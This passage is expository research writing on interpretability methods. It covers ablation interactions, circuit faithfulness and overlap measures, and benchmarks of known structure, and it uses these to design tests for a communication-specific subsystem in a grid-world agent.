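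Interactions also occur between components. For two components, A and B,

removal effect of both = removal effect of A + removal effect of B + interaction between them

When two sets of units can each trigger a message, disabling either set alone has no effect, but disabling both stops the message. The joint effect of 1 is the sum of two individual effects of 0 and an interaction of 1 (1 = 0 + 0 + 1). Twenty units form 190 pairs and more than a million larger groups, so the experimenter can't test them all.

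Some groups of attention heads interact strongly. Removing the 26 heads that earlier researchers had identified as the model's mechanism for the task lowered its preference for the right name by 4.75, but removing all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads helped the model while the 26 were working, but pushed it towards the wrong name once those 26 were removed. Similarly, ablating a communication-specific subsystem could damage an agent's messages more than ablating the whole layer.

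Even a strongly negative interaction doesn't show which component backs up which. Removing the name movers barely changed the effects of three of the four backup heads that behave like them, though all three had negative interactions with the network as a whole. The removal effect of another backup head, which had a small interaction overall, rose from 0.05 to 0.31.

Vig and colleagues had already found signs of interaction between neurons. In GPT-2 small, the neurons' separate effects added up to 4.0, but patching all of them together had an effect of 112.3. Their measure, a proportional change in a ratio, can exaggerate such a gap. If a hundred neurons each independently raised the ratio by 5 per cent, their separate effects would add up to 5, but their joint effect would be about 130. Vig and colleagues report consistent results with other measures. An experimenter testing the agent should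 still choose the scale before looking at the data.

### Stopping the backups

In a standard philosophical example of this problem, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock hits first and breaks it. If she hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have broken it, so her throw seems to have made no difference. The solution is to hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hits. The bottle then survives unless Suzy throws.

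In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) do the same with language models. When they remove a component's contribution, they also hold some later components at their pre-removal activity so that these can't compensate. They choose different later components each time and average the results. In GPT-2 small, ordinary removal had an effect of 0.14 for the name movers and 0.74 for their backups. With later components held fixed, the name movers had the larger effect, at 1.16 compared with 0.60 for the backups.

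The remedy of holding every later component fixed doesn't work equally well in every model. In searches for the parts of a model behind a task, it made the results worse in GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. In Qwen3-1.7B, the parts found with it were more specific to the task but less necessary for it. In the grid-world agent, the later components would include the same hidden units at later time steps, since the network is recurrent.

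### From components to circuits

Because components work together, researchers often look for a whole circuit, a small part of a network that reproduces its behaviour on a task when they overwrite everything else. A circuit usually consists of connections between components. To test one, they give the network a normal input but fill every connection outside the circuit with its activity on a contrasting input. The result is the circuit's faithfulness:

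F = (m_circuit − m_contrast) / (m_intact − m_contrast)

Here m measures performance, for example as the probability of sending the right symbol. If the intact agent sends D with probability 0.85, the contrasting situation gives 0.05 and the circuit alone gives 0.74, then F = 0.69/0.80, or 86 per cent.

Hanna and colleagues used circuits to test whether language models have separate mechanisms for formal language skills, such as grammar, and functional ones, such as keeping track of objects or recalling facts. Their design is the best template for a study of communication, though they didn't study communication itself. They used five language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. The five formal tasks included making verbs agree with their subjects and forming the plurals of made-up words. The five functional tasks included naming a country's capital and remembering which object was in which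 box.

For each task, they used 500 pairs of inputs to estimate the indirect effect of every connection. Patching millions of connections one by one would take too long, so they estimated each effect by multiplying the change by the gradient, a method that can also rank neurons by influence, and averaged the gradient over several points between the two inputs. They then took the smallest set of top-ranked connections with a faithfulness of at least 85 per cent.

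### Overlap between circuits

The simplest way to compare two circuits is their intersection over union:

IoU = connections in both circuits / connections in at least one

If circuits of 100 and 150 connections share 30, their intersection over union (IoU) is 30/220, or 0.14. A difference in size limits the score, even if the larger circuit contains all of the smaller one. The subject–verb circuits contained 0.71 per cent of a model's connections on average, and the circuits for answering questions about coloured objects contained 3.00 per cent, so circuits of these sizes couldn't score above 0.24.

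The median IoU was 0.15 between formal tasks, 0.11 between functional tasks and 0.11 between a formal and a functional task. Formal tasks overlapped hardly more with one another than with functional tasks, so there was no sign of a single set of connections for formal language. The largest overlap, 0.43, was between naming a country's capital and naming the country a capital belongs to, which are nearly the same task.

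A median IoU of 0.11 is low but well above chance, since two random circuits that each contained 2 per cent of the connections would have an IoU of about 0.01. Some of the overlap came from a "backbone" of feed-forward layers that appeared in every circuit. Removing the connections common to all the tasks at least halved the circuits' size but lowered the median IoU only to 0.10.

Hanna and colleagues also checked whether the overlap arose because they had put the functional tasks into words. They tested one model on bare sums and on repeating the last of four random tokens, neither of which involves grammar. The circuits for these tasks still had an average IoU of 0.09 with those for the formal tasks.

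### Can one task's circuit perform another task?

The second comparison is cross-task faithfulness. The experimenter runs the network on task A but keeps normal activity only in the connections from task B's circuit, filling the rest with activity from A's own contrasting inputs:

F(A, B) = (m_A with B's circuit − m_A contrast) / (m_A intact − m_A contrast)

Only the list of connections carries over from task B to task A. By this measure, the formal and functional tasks separated. The median was 0.11 within the formal group and 0.14 within the functional group. Between the groups, it was 0.01 in one direction and 0.05 in the other. When the researchers clustered the tasks by which circuits could perform them, all the formal tasks fell into one cluster. The separation was even clearer with circuits made of whole components or single neurons.

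The two measures disagree because IoU counts every connection equally, while cross-task faithfulness gives more weight to connections that affect performance. Two circuits of 100 connections that share only ten have an IoU of 0.05. If those ten account for most of the effect in both tasks, each circuit may still perform the other's task fairly well. If the circuits share 80 connections but one lacks a connection that the other's task requires, the IoU is 0.67 and the cross-task faithfulness may be close to zero.

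Cross-task faithfulness can also differ by direction. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024), an earlier paper by Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, compared the circuit for naming a capital's country with the circuit for naming the category something belongs to. The two circuits had a component overlap of 0.58. The category circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit had a faithfulness of only 0.2 on the category task.

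Hanna and colleagues consider cross-task faithfulness a valid measure of whether two tasks share a mechanism. It is more useful here than a list of shared connections, which doesn't show whether either task depends on them. But a circuit can score well on another task partly because it leaves out connections that work against the right answer. A median faithfulness of 0.11 also means a typical formal circuit recovered about a ninth of the model's performance on another formal task, so the evidence for a common formal mechanism is still thin.

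The agent has a communication-specific subsystem only if its communicative tasks share machinery with one another that they don't share with the control tasks. A difference between the circuits for messaging and acting isn't enough. In the language models, most pairs of tasks had fairly separate circuits, whichever group they came from. An agent that had learned informing by symbol and informing by movement as two unrelated skills would also use different circuits for messages and ordinary moves.

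### Changing the symbols but not the task

In *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026) ran a language-model equivalent of the coded lock test. They compared circuits for three kinds of task in five models. In the first task, the model worked out an expression such as 2 * 1 + 3. In the second, it did the same calculation with everything written in words. In the third, it rewrote the expression from figures into words without calculating anything.

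The two calculating tasks had relatively similar circuits, while writing out the expression used a noticeably different one. If circuits depended mainly on the input and output symbols, the first and third tasks should have had similar circuits, since both start from the same expression. The ability a task required therefore mattered more than its format. A communication-specific subsystem should produce the same pattern, with the circuit for informing by symbol closer to the one for informing by movement than to the one for the lock.

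Circuit size affected the result. In Llama-3.1-8B, when Kisako and colleagues took the top 2.5 per cent of connections for every task, the circuit for writing out expressions could also do a fair amount of arithmetic. They suspect it contained connections unnecessary for its own task. In Qwen3-8B, this kind of transfer was weaker when they used only as many connections as were needed to reach 85 per cent faithfulness.

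They also gave the models two parsing tasks, one on sentences and one on arithmetic expressions, because linguists have long compared the nested structure of the two. The circuit for each task could not do the other. Behaviors that seem obviously similar to the experimenter, such as pointing and using a symbol, may not share any mechanism in the network.

### When every circuit includes the same parts

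High overlap can also mislead. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, ablated circuits for six tasks in five language models. They compared the damage to each task from ablating its own circuit with the average damage from ablating the other five tasks' circuits. For circuits made of attention heads and feed-forward blocks, the difference was only 0.7 percentage points of accuracy. With a second method of finding circuits, the difference was 5.4 points. On most tasks, these circuits passed the usual test of necessity, which is that ablating them does more harm than ablating random components, but they were nearly as necessary for unrelated tasks.

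Circuits made of individual neurons were much more specific, with differences of 29.4 and 26.8 points, but they varied from one example of a task to the next. Typically, 88.6 per cent of the components important for one example were important in at least half of the examples, compared with 3.9 per cent of the neurons. An experimenter studying the agent might therefore find specific neurons for each message but no stable set for messages in general.

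The method used to find circuits can affect their overlap more than the task does. In a comparison of whole components, the circuits that two methods found for the same task had an overlap of 0.23, while the circuits that one method found for different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. Hanna and colleagues found little overlap between most tasks even when they compared whole components, so there is no standard figure for judging an agent's circuits. The experimenter has to use one method throughout and compare the overlap among communicative tasks with the overlap among control tasks in the same agent.

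### The same design for messaging and acting

The grid-world agent has only two informing tasks, so there is only one pair for measuring what communicative tasks have in common. Hanna and colleagues had ten pairs in each group. The experimenter could get more pairs by creating six communicative tasks, in which the agent communicates three things, such as where the goal is, where a trap is and which door to hold open, each by symbol and by movement. Six control tasks would use the same information and outputs, but the agent would have nobody to inform and would enter a code at a panel or walk somewhere itself.

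Nine of the 15 pairs of communicative tasks share either a subject or a type of output, which could account for any similarity between their circuits. The other six pairs, such as symbols about the goal and movements about the trap, share only their purpose. The experimenter should compare these six with the 12 pairs that differ in subject, type of output and purpose, such as symbols about the goal and walking round the trap alone.

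Every task also needs a contrast between two conditions. If the experimenter only moves the goal, the circuits will consist largely of the pathway that carries the goal's location to the outputs, which communicating and acting may well share. A better contrast is between cases where the output is still worth producing and cases where it isn't. The experimenter can vary whether the partner already has the information in the communicative tasks, and whether the door is already open or the reward is already gone in the controls.

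Unlike a language model, the agent has separate outputs for symbols and moves. A circuit for informing by symbol contains no connections to the four moves, so it would score zero on informing by movement even if the two tasks shared many connections within the hidden layer. The experimenter should therefore leave all the connections to the outputs intact in every test, and search for circuits only among the 10,000 connections from the 100 hidden units back to the hidden layer.

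These invented scores show the cross-task faithfulness that a communication-specific subsystem might produce in the original five tasks.

| Circuit found on | Inform by symbol | Inform by movement | Coded lock | Navigate alone | Intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inform by symbol | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Inform by movement | 0.47 | 0.87 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Coded lock | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.86 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
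| Navigate alone | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.89 | 0.11 |

Each informing circuit recovers about half of the agent's performance on the other informing task (0.52 and 0.47), and no more than 0.15 on any control. High scores on interception would have suggested a partner model rather than a communication subsystem. If both cross-task scores had been 0.05, messaging would still have looked separate from acting, but the agent would have had two unrelated ways of informing its partner and no communication subsystem.

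To estimate a ceiling for these scores, the experimenter can find two circuits for the same task, each from a different half of the episodes, and compare them. The experimenter can also vary the maps and partners to test how well a circuit found on one version of the task works on another, as *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) does with variants of language tasks. If a circuit for informing by symbol fails with a new partner, its failure on informing by movement is only weak evidence that the two ways of informing use different circuits.

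For the 12-task version, the experimenter can calculate how often randomly assigned labels would produce a difference this large. The tasks form six pairs, each with a communicative task and its matching control, so there are 2⁶ = 64 ways to label one task in each pair as communicative. If the true labels give the largest difference of all 64, the p-value is 1/64. As with ablation, the experimenter should repeat the test on several agents.

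The test also works for a language-model agent that writes a note to a colleague or in a private file. For the note to a colleague, the contrast is whether the colleague has just mentioned the server's name, and the output is the probability that the model writes the name next. The same contrast should have almost no total effect on the private note, and the faithfulness score would be meaningless because it divides by that effect. So the private note needs its own contrast, such as whether the file already contains the name.

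Faithfulness shows that a circuit is enough for a task, but a communication-specific subsystem must be one that the agent needs. The last step is therefore to overwrite only the connections that both informing circuits share and the control circuits lack. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan and colleagues score such a test by subtracting the average share of performance lost on other tasks from the share lost on the target task. If the agent loses 0.70 of its performance on informing by symbol, and 0.05, 0.02 and 0.06 on the three controls, the score is 0.66. Some of the circuits they tested in language models scored below zero even though performance on the target task fell sharply, because performance on the other tasks fell more.

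As with the double-dissociation index, the score can be good even when performance on a control task is impaired, so each control also has to stay within its equivalence bound.

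## Checking the tests on networks of known structure

To measure how often the tests give wrong answers, an experimenter has to run them on agents whose structure is already known. An experimenter who measures a double-dissociation index of 0.38, for example, needs to know how often an agent with no communication-specific subsystem would score that high (the false-positive rate) and how often the test would miss a subsystem that exists (the false-negative rate). Comparisons with random units and shuffled labels show only what chance would produce, and an agent with a partner model could score above chance on many of the tests without having any part that serves only communication.

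### Lesions in a simulated microprocessor

Jonas and Kording (*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, 2017) tried neuroscience methods on a chip that engineers understand completely, the processor of an early Atari games console. They simulated its 3,510 transistors, disabled them one at a time, and checked whether the chip could still start Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games. For another 200 transistors, disabling one stopped two of the games, and for 186 it stopped only one.

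Each transistor on the chip belongs to a simple part, such as an adder, that any program might use, but a researcher who relied on single dissociations would conclude that 186 of them are for particular games. The lesion results correctly show that some transistors are necessary for Donkey Kong and not for the other two games. The mistake is to infer a function from so few behaviours. The grid-world experimenter has only two informing tasks and could easily make the same mistake, so a further test should check that ablating a candidate subsystem also impairs informing tasks that were not used to find it.

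Transistor activity was also misleading. The switching rates of some transistors depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel drawn. Jonas and Kording show five of these transistors, none of which has a direct role in setting that brightness. They argue that lesions would reveal more if the experimenter controlled exactly which code the chip was running. Matched tasks give an experimenter some of this control over an agent.

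### A blind trial

The experimenter could train 120 agents, 30 to match each of the four rival accounts. A colleague would then give the agents code numbers and shuffle the order of their hidden units, so that neither the labels nor the order reveals which units are important. The four types should have similar success rates on the five tasks, or the scores could reveal an agent's type before anyone ablates a unit.

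The experimenter then runs every test with thresholds fixed in advance. For each test and agent, they name one of the four accounts or answer "undecided". The colleague reveals the types only afterwards. These invented verdicts show what one test might produce.

| Structure built into the agent | Verdict: communication-specific | Verdict: another account | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication-specific | 24 | 3 | 3 |
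| Symbol output | 1 | 27 | 2 |
| Partner modelling | 7 | 20 | 3 |
| Shared machinery | 1 | 24 | 5 |

The test missed 6 of the 30 communication-specific subsystems, a false-negative rate of 20 per cent. It wrongly reported such a subsystem in 9 of the other 90 agents, a false-positive rate of 10 per cent. But 7 of those 9 had a partner model, and among agents with partner models the false-positive rate was 23 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 12 to 41. The experimenter might make the interception task harder to reduce these errors. They would then need to evaluate the revised test on new agents, because a test tuned on these 120 would look more accurate on them than it is.

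These rates don't directly give the probability that a positive verdict is right, which also depends on how common such subsystems are. If 25 of every 100 agents have one, the test will detect 20 of them and report about 7.5 that don't exist, so 73 per cent of its positive verdicts will be right. If only 5 in 100 have one, it will detect 4 and wrongly report 9.5, and only 30 per cent will be right. (Both figures assume that the other three accounts are equally common.)

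### Networks with a built-in algorithm

A blind trial needs agents with a known structure, and the most direct way to get one is to write the structure yourself. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. One of its programs computes the fraction of letters so far that are "x". In the compiled network, a feed-forward layer marks each "x", an attention head averages the marks, and each of the two results is stored in a direction that nothing else uses.

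A method that can't find this structure is clearly failing, but finding it may be easy. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench* that most weights and activations in such a network are zero. For their own benchmark, they trained 86 small transformers, each to implement a known algorithm. During training, they copied a component's activity from one input into a run on another, and penalized the network if its output didn't change as the algorithm predicted.

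This procedure alone left other components free to influence the output. Gupta and colleagues therefore also overwrote the components that the algorithm doesn't use, and penalised any resulting change in the output. They trained the 16 main networks until each network passed every validation check of both kinds. Later tests with mean ablation agreed with the intended structure, but with zero ablation some supposedly unused components affected the output. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the built-in circuits may not be entirely accurate, but note that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable.

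An experimenter could adapt this training to the grid-world agent. For the communication-specific type, 20 of the 100 hidden units would record whether the partner needs to be told something. When training copies in their activity from an episode where the partner has already seen the goal, the agent should stop informing, whether by symbol or by movement. The same change should have no effect on the lock, navigation or interception. The other types need only a different variable in the 20 units:

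- For symbol output, the units hold the symbol to emit, to a partner or at the lock.
- For partner modelling, they record what the partner has seen, and the agent uses this for interception as well as informing.
- For shared machinery, they record whether the task still needs doing, and the agent uses this in all five tasks.

These agents are trained by copying activity between episodes, which is also how resampled ablation and causal mediation work, so both methods would probably make fewer errors on them than on ordinary agents. The trial should therefore also include agents that acquired their structure in another way. *Emergence of functionally differentiated structures via mutual information minimization* describes recurrent networks trained to reduce the information that two groups of units share. Without this constraint, the networks mixed two independent memory channels in the same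 units. Networks trained with and without it could serve as positive and negative controls.

The experimenter also has to check that training produced the intended structure. In *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026), 20 networks trained to follow randomly assigned rules for reading images of digits read them as intended 98 per cent of the time. For five other networks, the correct answer depended on the digits' shapes, but the ink colour always gave the same information during training, and the networks answered perfectly by reading the colour. Similarly, an agent meant to track what its partner knows could learn to react to something that always accompanies that knowledge, such as the direction the partner faces.

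### Error rates of circuit methods

*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) compared three circuit-finding methods on 16 InterpBench networks, whose structure is known. Missed connections made up 72 to 81 per cent of the methods' errors, and the rest were connections that weren't part of the true circuit. If the same held for the grid-world agent, a low overlap between its two informing circuits would be weak evidence against a communication-specific subsystem, because each search could have missed connections that the circuits share.

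Researchers can also use known circuits to find faults in the score they use to choose between circuits. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replaced some parts of circuits from earlier work to make many alternatives of equal size. They measured a circuit's faithfulness by how closely its output probabilities matched the intact model's, then checked whether the more faithful of two circuits also better reproduced the model's answers on new inputs. Across ten InterpBench networks, the faithfulness score with resampled ablation favoured the worse alternative in 0.7 to 16.3 per cent of pairs, depending on the task.

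The type of ablation could matter much more than the task. When a pretrained language model had to complete a year with a later one, the error rate was 4.4 per cent with resampling and 53.4 per cent with zeros. Geng and colleagues attribute such errors partly to the altered signals a circuit receives when everything around it is overwritten. When they restored some of the original signals in 100 selected cases, 96 of the wrong preferences reversed. But they judged which circuit was better by how well it reproduced answers, again under resampling, so their error rates don't measure how often faithfulness picks the wrong mechanism.

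### Separate wiring and separate functions

A designer might try to produce a positive control more simply, by giving the agent two groups of units with few connections between them. Béna and Goodman's networks show how few connections there would have to be. In the first version of their study, from 2021, they connected two recurrent subnetworks of 100 neurons each and showed each a different handwritten digit. The network had to name one of the digits if both were odd or both were even, and the other digit otherwise. Each subnetwork could therefore recognise its own digit and need only one bit from the other subnetwork, the parity of the other digit.

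They measured specialisation in three ways. First, they froze the trained subnetworks and retrained a narrow bottleneck layer to identify a digit from one subnetwork's activity. Second, they searched for a mask that kept only the weights needed to recognise one digit, and checked which subnetwork those weights were in. Third, they measured how strongly a subnetwork's activity stayed correlated when they held one digit fixed and varied the other.

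The bottleneck and correlation measures showed specialisation in the subnetworks only when structural modularity, Q, exceeded about 0.49, where the maximum is 0.5. By the formula for Q, that leaves about 1 per cent of the possible cross-connections, or roughly 100 out of 10,000 in each direction. The weight mask began to show specialisation at a Q of about 0.4, so an experimenter who used only this measure would have found specialisation in networks where the other two measures showed none.

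The retrained readout also did well when the recurrent weights were random, so any test that trains a new readout needs an untrained copy of the agent as a control.

The final version, published in 2025, uses the smaller 25-neuron modules and replaces the weight mask with an ablation. All three measures now go through the same calculation. If M is a module's accuracy or correlation for a digit and b is the value expected with no relationship, the normalised value is (M − b)/(1 − b). Each module's score is its normalised value for digit 1 minus its normalised value for digit 2, and lies between −1 and 1. The network's specialisation is half the absolute difference between the two modules' scores.

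For example, suppose that probes correctly identify a module's own digit 91 per cent of the time and the other digit 37 per cent of the time. Guessing would be right 10 per cent of the time. The normalised values are 0.9 and 0.3, so the module scores 0.6. If the second module does the reverse, it scores −0.6, and the network's specialisation is 0.6.

The three measures gave similar results, which Béna and Goodman take as a sign that they capture something real. But they agree partly because all three concern the digit information in a module's activity. Even the ablation measures how much accuracy a newly trained readout loses, not how much worse the network performs its original task. The measures can therefore miss specialisation. When each module had its own output and the network used the more confident one, the same module's output was often used every time, while the other module supplied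 context. The module producing the answers needed information about both digits, so it counted as unspecialised even though the two modules had different roles.

When each module received only its own digit, specialisation depended most on having few cross-connections. When both modules received both digits, it depended most on having few neurons, and the modules specialised once a single module was too small to recognise both digits. The grid-world agent's hidden units all receive the same observations, so reducing their number would probably encourage specialisation better than removing connections.

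Specialisation also changed within a single run. With many cross-connections, it collapsed as soon as the modules exchanged information. While only one digit was visible, the module that normally handled the other digit began to represent the visible one. A test on the agent could therefore give different results before and after the partner appears. The experimenter should calibrate the test at the same points in a run at which they plan to use it.

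### Agents with a separate message network

Some agents are designed with a separate part for messages. Canesse, Goupil and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Communication from Policy*, built one called SLIM to shrink the messages without shrinking the representation used to choose actions. An encoder condenses the agent's observation into a representation. One branch compresses this representation further into a message, while the policy receives the full representation and a summary of the team's messages. *Learning to Communicate Using Counterfactual Reasoning* (2020) goes further and uses one policy for messages and another for actions. Both take the observation and the incoming messages as input.

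These designs may not be ready-made positive controls, because the part that composes messages isn't necessarily communication-specific. SLIM's encoder serves both branches, so most of the computation that selects what to tell teammates could happen there. The message branch might then only compress the result, making it closer to a symbol-output subsystem. Canesse and colleagues' tasks can't distinguish these possibilities, because they don't require agents to use the message channel for anything except messages, or to inform one another by moving.

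The message branch can even serve the sender. In two of the environments, SLIM agents store past messages, including their own, and consult them when choosing actions. An agent could therefore use its own messages as notes to itself, as some of Nunley's simulated animals used their calls to keep fleeing. Ablating the branch would then impair the agent's movements too. To use these agents as a positive control, an experimenter has to train them on the five tasks and confirm that the branch is specific to communication. *On the Specialization of Neural Modules* makes the more general point that a modular design does not guarantee that the modules specialise.

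### From small networks to large ones

Gupta and colleagues seem to go too far in calling InterpBench a worst-case test, on the grounds that methods that fail on such simple networks won't give faithful results in the most advanced language models. They found that their training left very small gradients, which may explain why two gradient-based methods did poorly, and ordinary networks may not have such small gradients. Success on small networks is even harder to extrapolate than failure, because each InterpBench network performs only one task, while a language model performs thousands with overlapping sets of units.

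The measured error rates can't be assumed to hold for other networks either. In Geng and colleagues' comparison with resampled ablation, the rates for four tasks in pretrained language models ranged from 4.4 to 7.8 per cent, within the range for the InterpBench networks. But the highest rate among those small networks was more than twenty times the lowest, so a rate measured on one of them would have been a poor guide even to the others.

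An agent's size may also affect how common communication-specific subsystems are. If scarce resources encourage specialisation in agents, as they did in Béna and Goodman's modules, such subsystems will be rarer in larger agents. A positive result will then be less likely to be correct, even if the test's error rates stay the same.

The experimenter can repeat the blind trial with agents of 100, 400 and 1,600 hidden units and see whether the error rates rise with size. For a language model, they could train known mechanisms into copies of the model, which would preserve its size and most of its other abilities. Benchmarks are starting to include pretrained models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes MIB, a 2025 benchmark that covers both synthetic and pretrained models, although nobody knows the complete true circuits of the pretrained ones.

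### How many agents to train

Agents with the same design and tasks can differ widely in success as well as in internal structure. Canesse and colleagues trained each design from four random starting points. On an easy traffic-junction task, SLIM succeeded 99.3 per cent of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points between runs. TarMAC, an earlier design with a separate message module, averaged 65.5 per cent, with a standard deviation of 29.6 points. The 95 per cent confidence interval for TarMAC's average runs from about 18 to 100 per cent. Testing the same four runs for longer would hardly narrow it.

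With N agents and E test episodes for each, the standard error of an average success rate is

SE = √[s²(agents)/N + s²(episodes)/(N × E)]

where s(agents) is the standard deviation between agents and s(episodes) is the standard deviation between episodes of the same agent. Suppose that ablation leaves agents with an average success rate of 50 per cent, and that this rate has a standard deviation of 10 points between agents. Single episodes, scored as 0 or 100, then have a standard deviation of about 50 points.

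| Agents | Episodes for each | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2,000 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 20,000 | 4.5 |
| 20 | 500 | 2.3 |

Running ten times as many episodes barely changes the standard error, but spreading the original 10,000 episodes over 20 agents instead of five halves it. Treating the 10,000 episodes from five agents as independent would give a standard error of 0.5 points, one-ninth of the correct value.

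Repeating an analysis on the same networks doesn't add to the sample. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* ran each method three times, and on 11 of the 16 networks no method's results varied. This shows that the methods are stable, but it doesn't show how another network trained on the same task would turn out. Two agents that learned together count as one training run, because each shaped the other's behaviour. Language models fine-tuned from the same original share most of their internal mechanisms, so they aren't independent either.

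If an experimenter finds a communication-specific subsystem in all five agents tested, and the test makes no errors, they can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that at least 55 per cent of agents trained this way have one. If they find one in 20 out of 20 agents, the figure rises to 86 per cent. Someone who wants to know about one particular agent, such as a language model already in use, can measure its scores without training others like it, and can run more episodes to make those scores more precise. But they still need many independently trained agents of known structure to find out how often such scores lead to the wrong conclusion.
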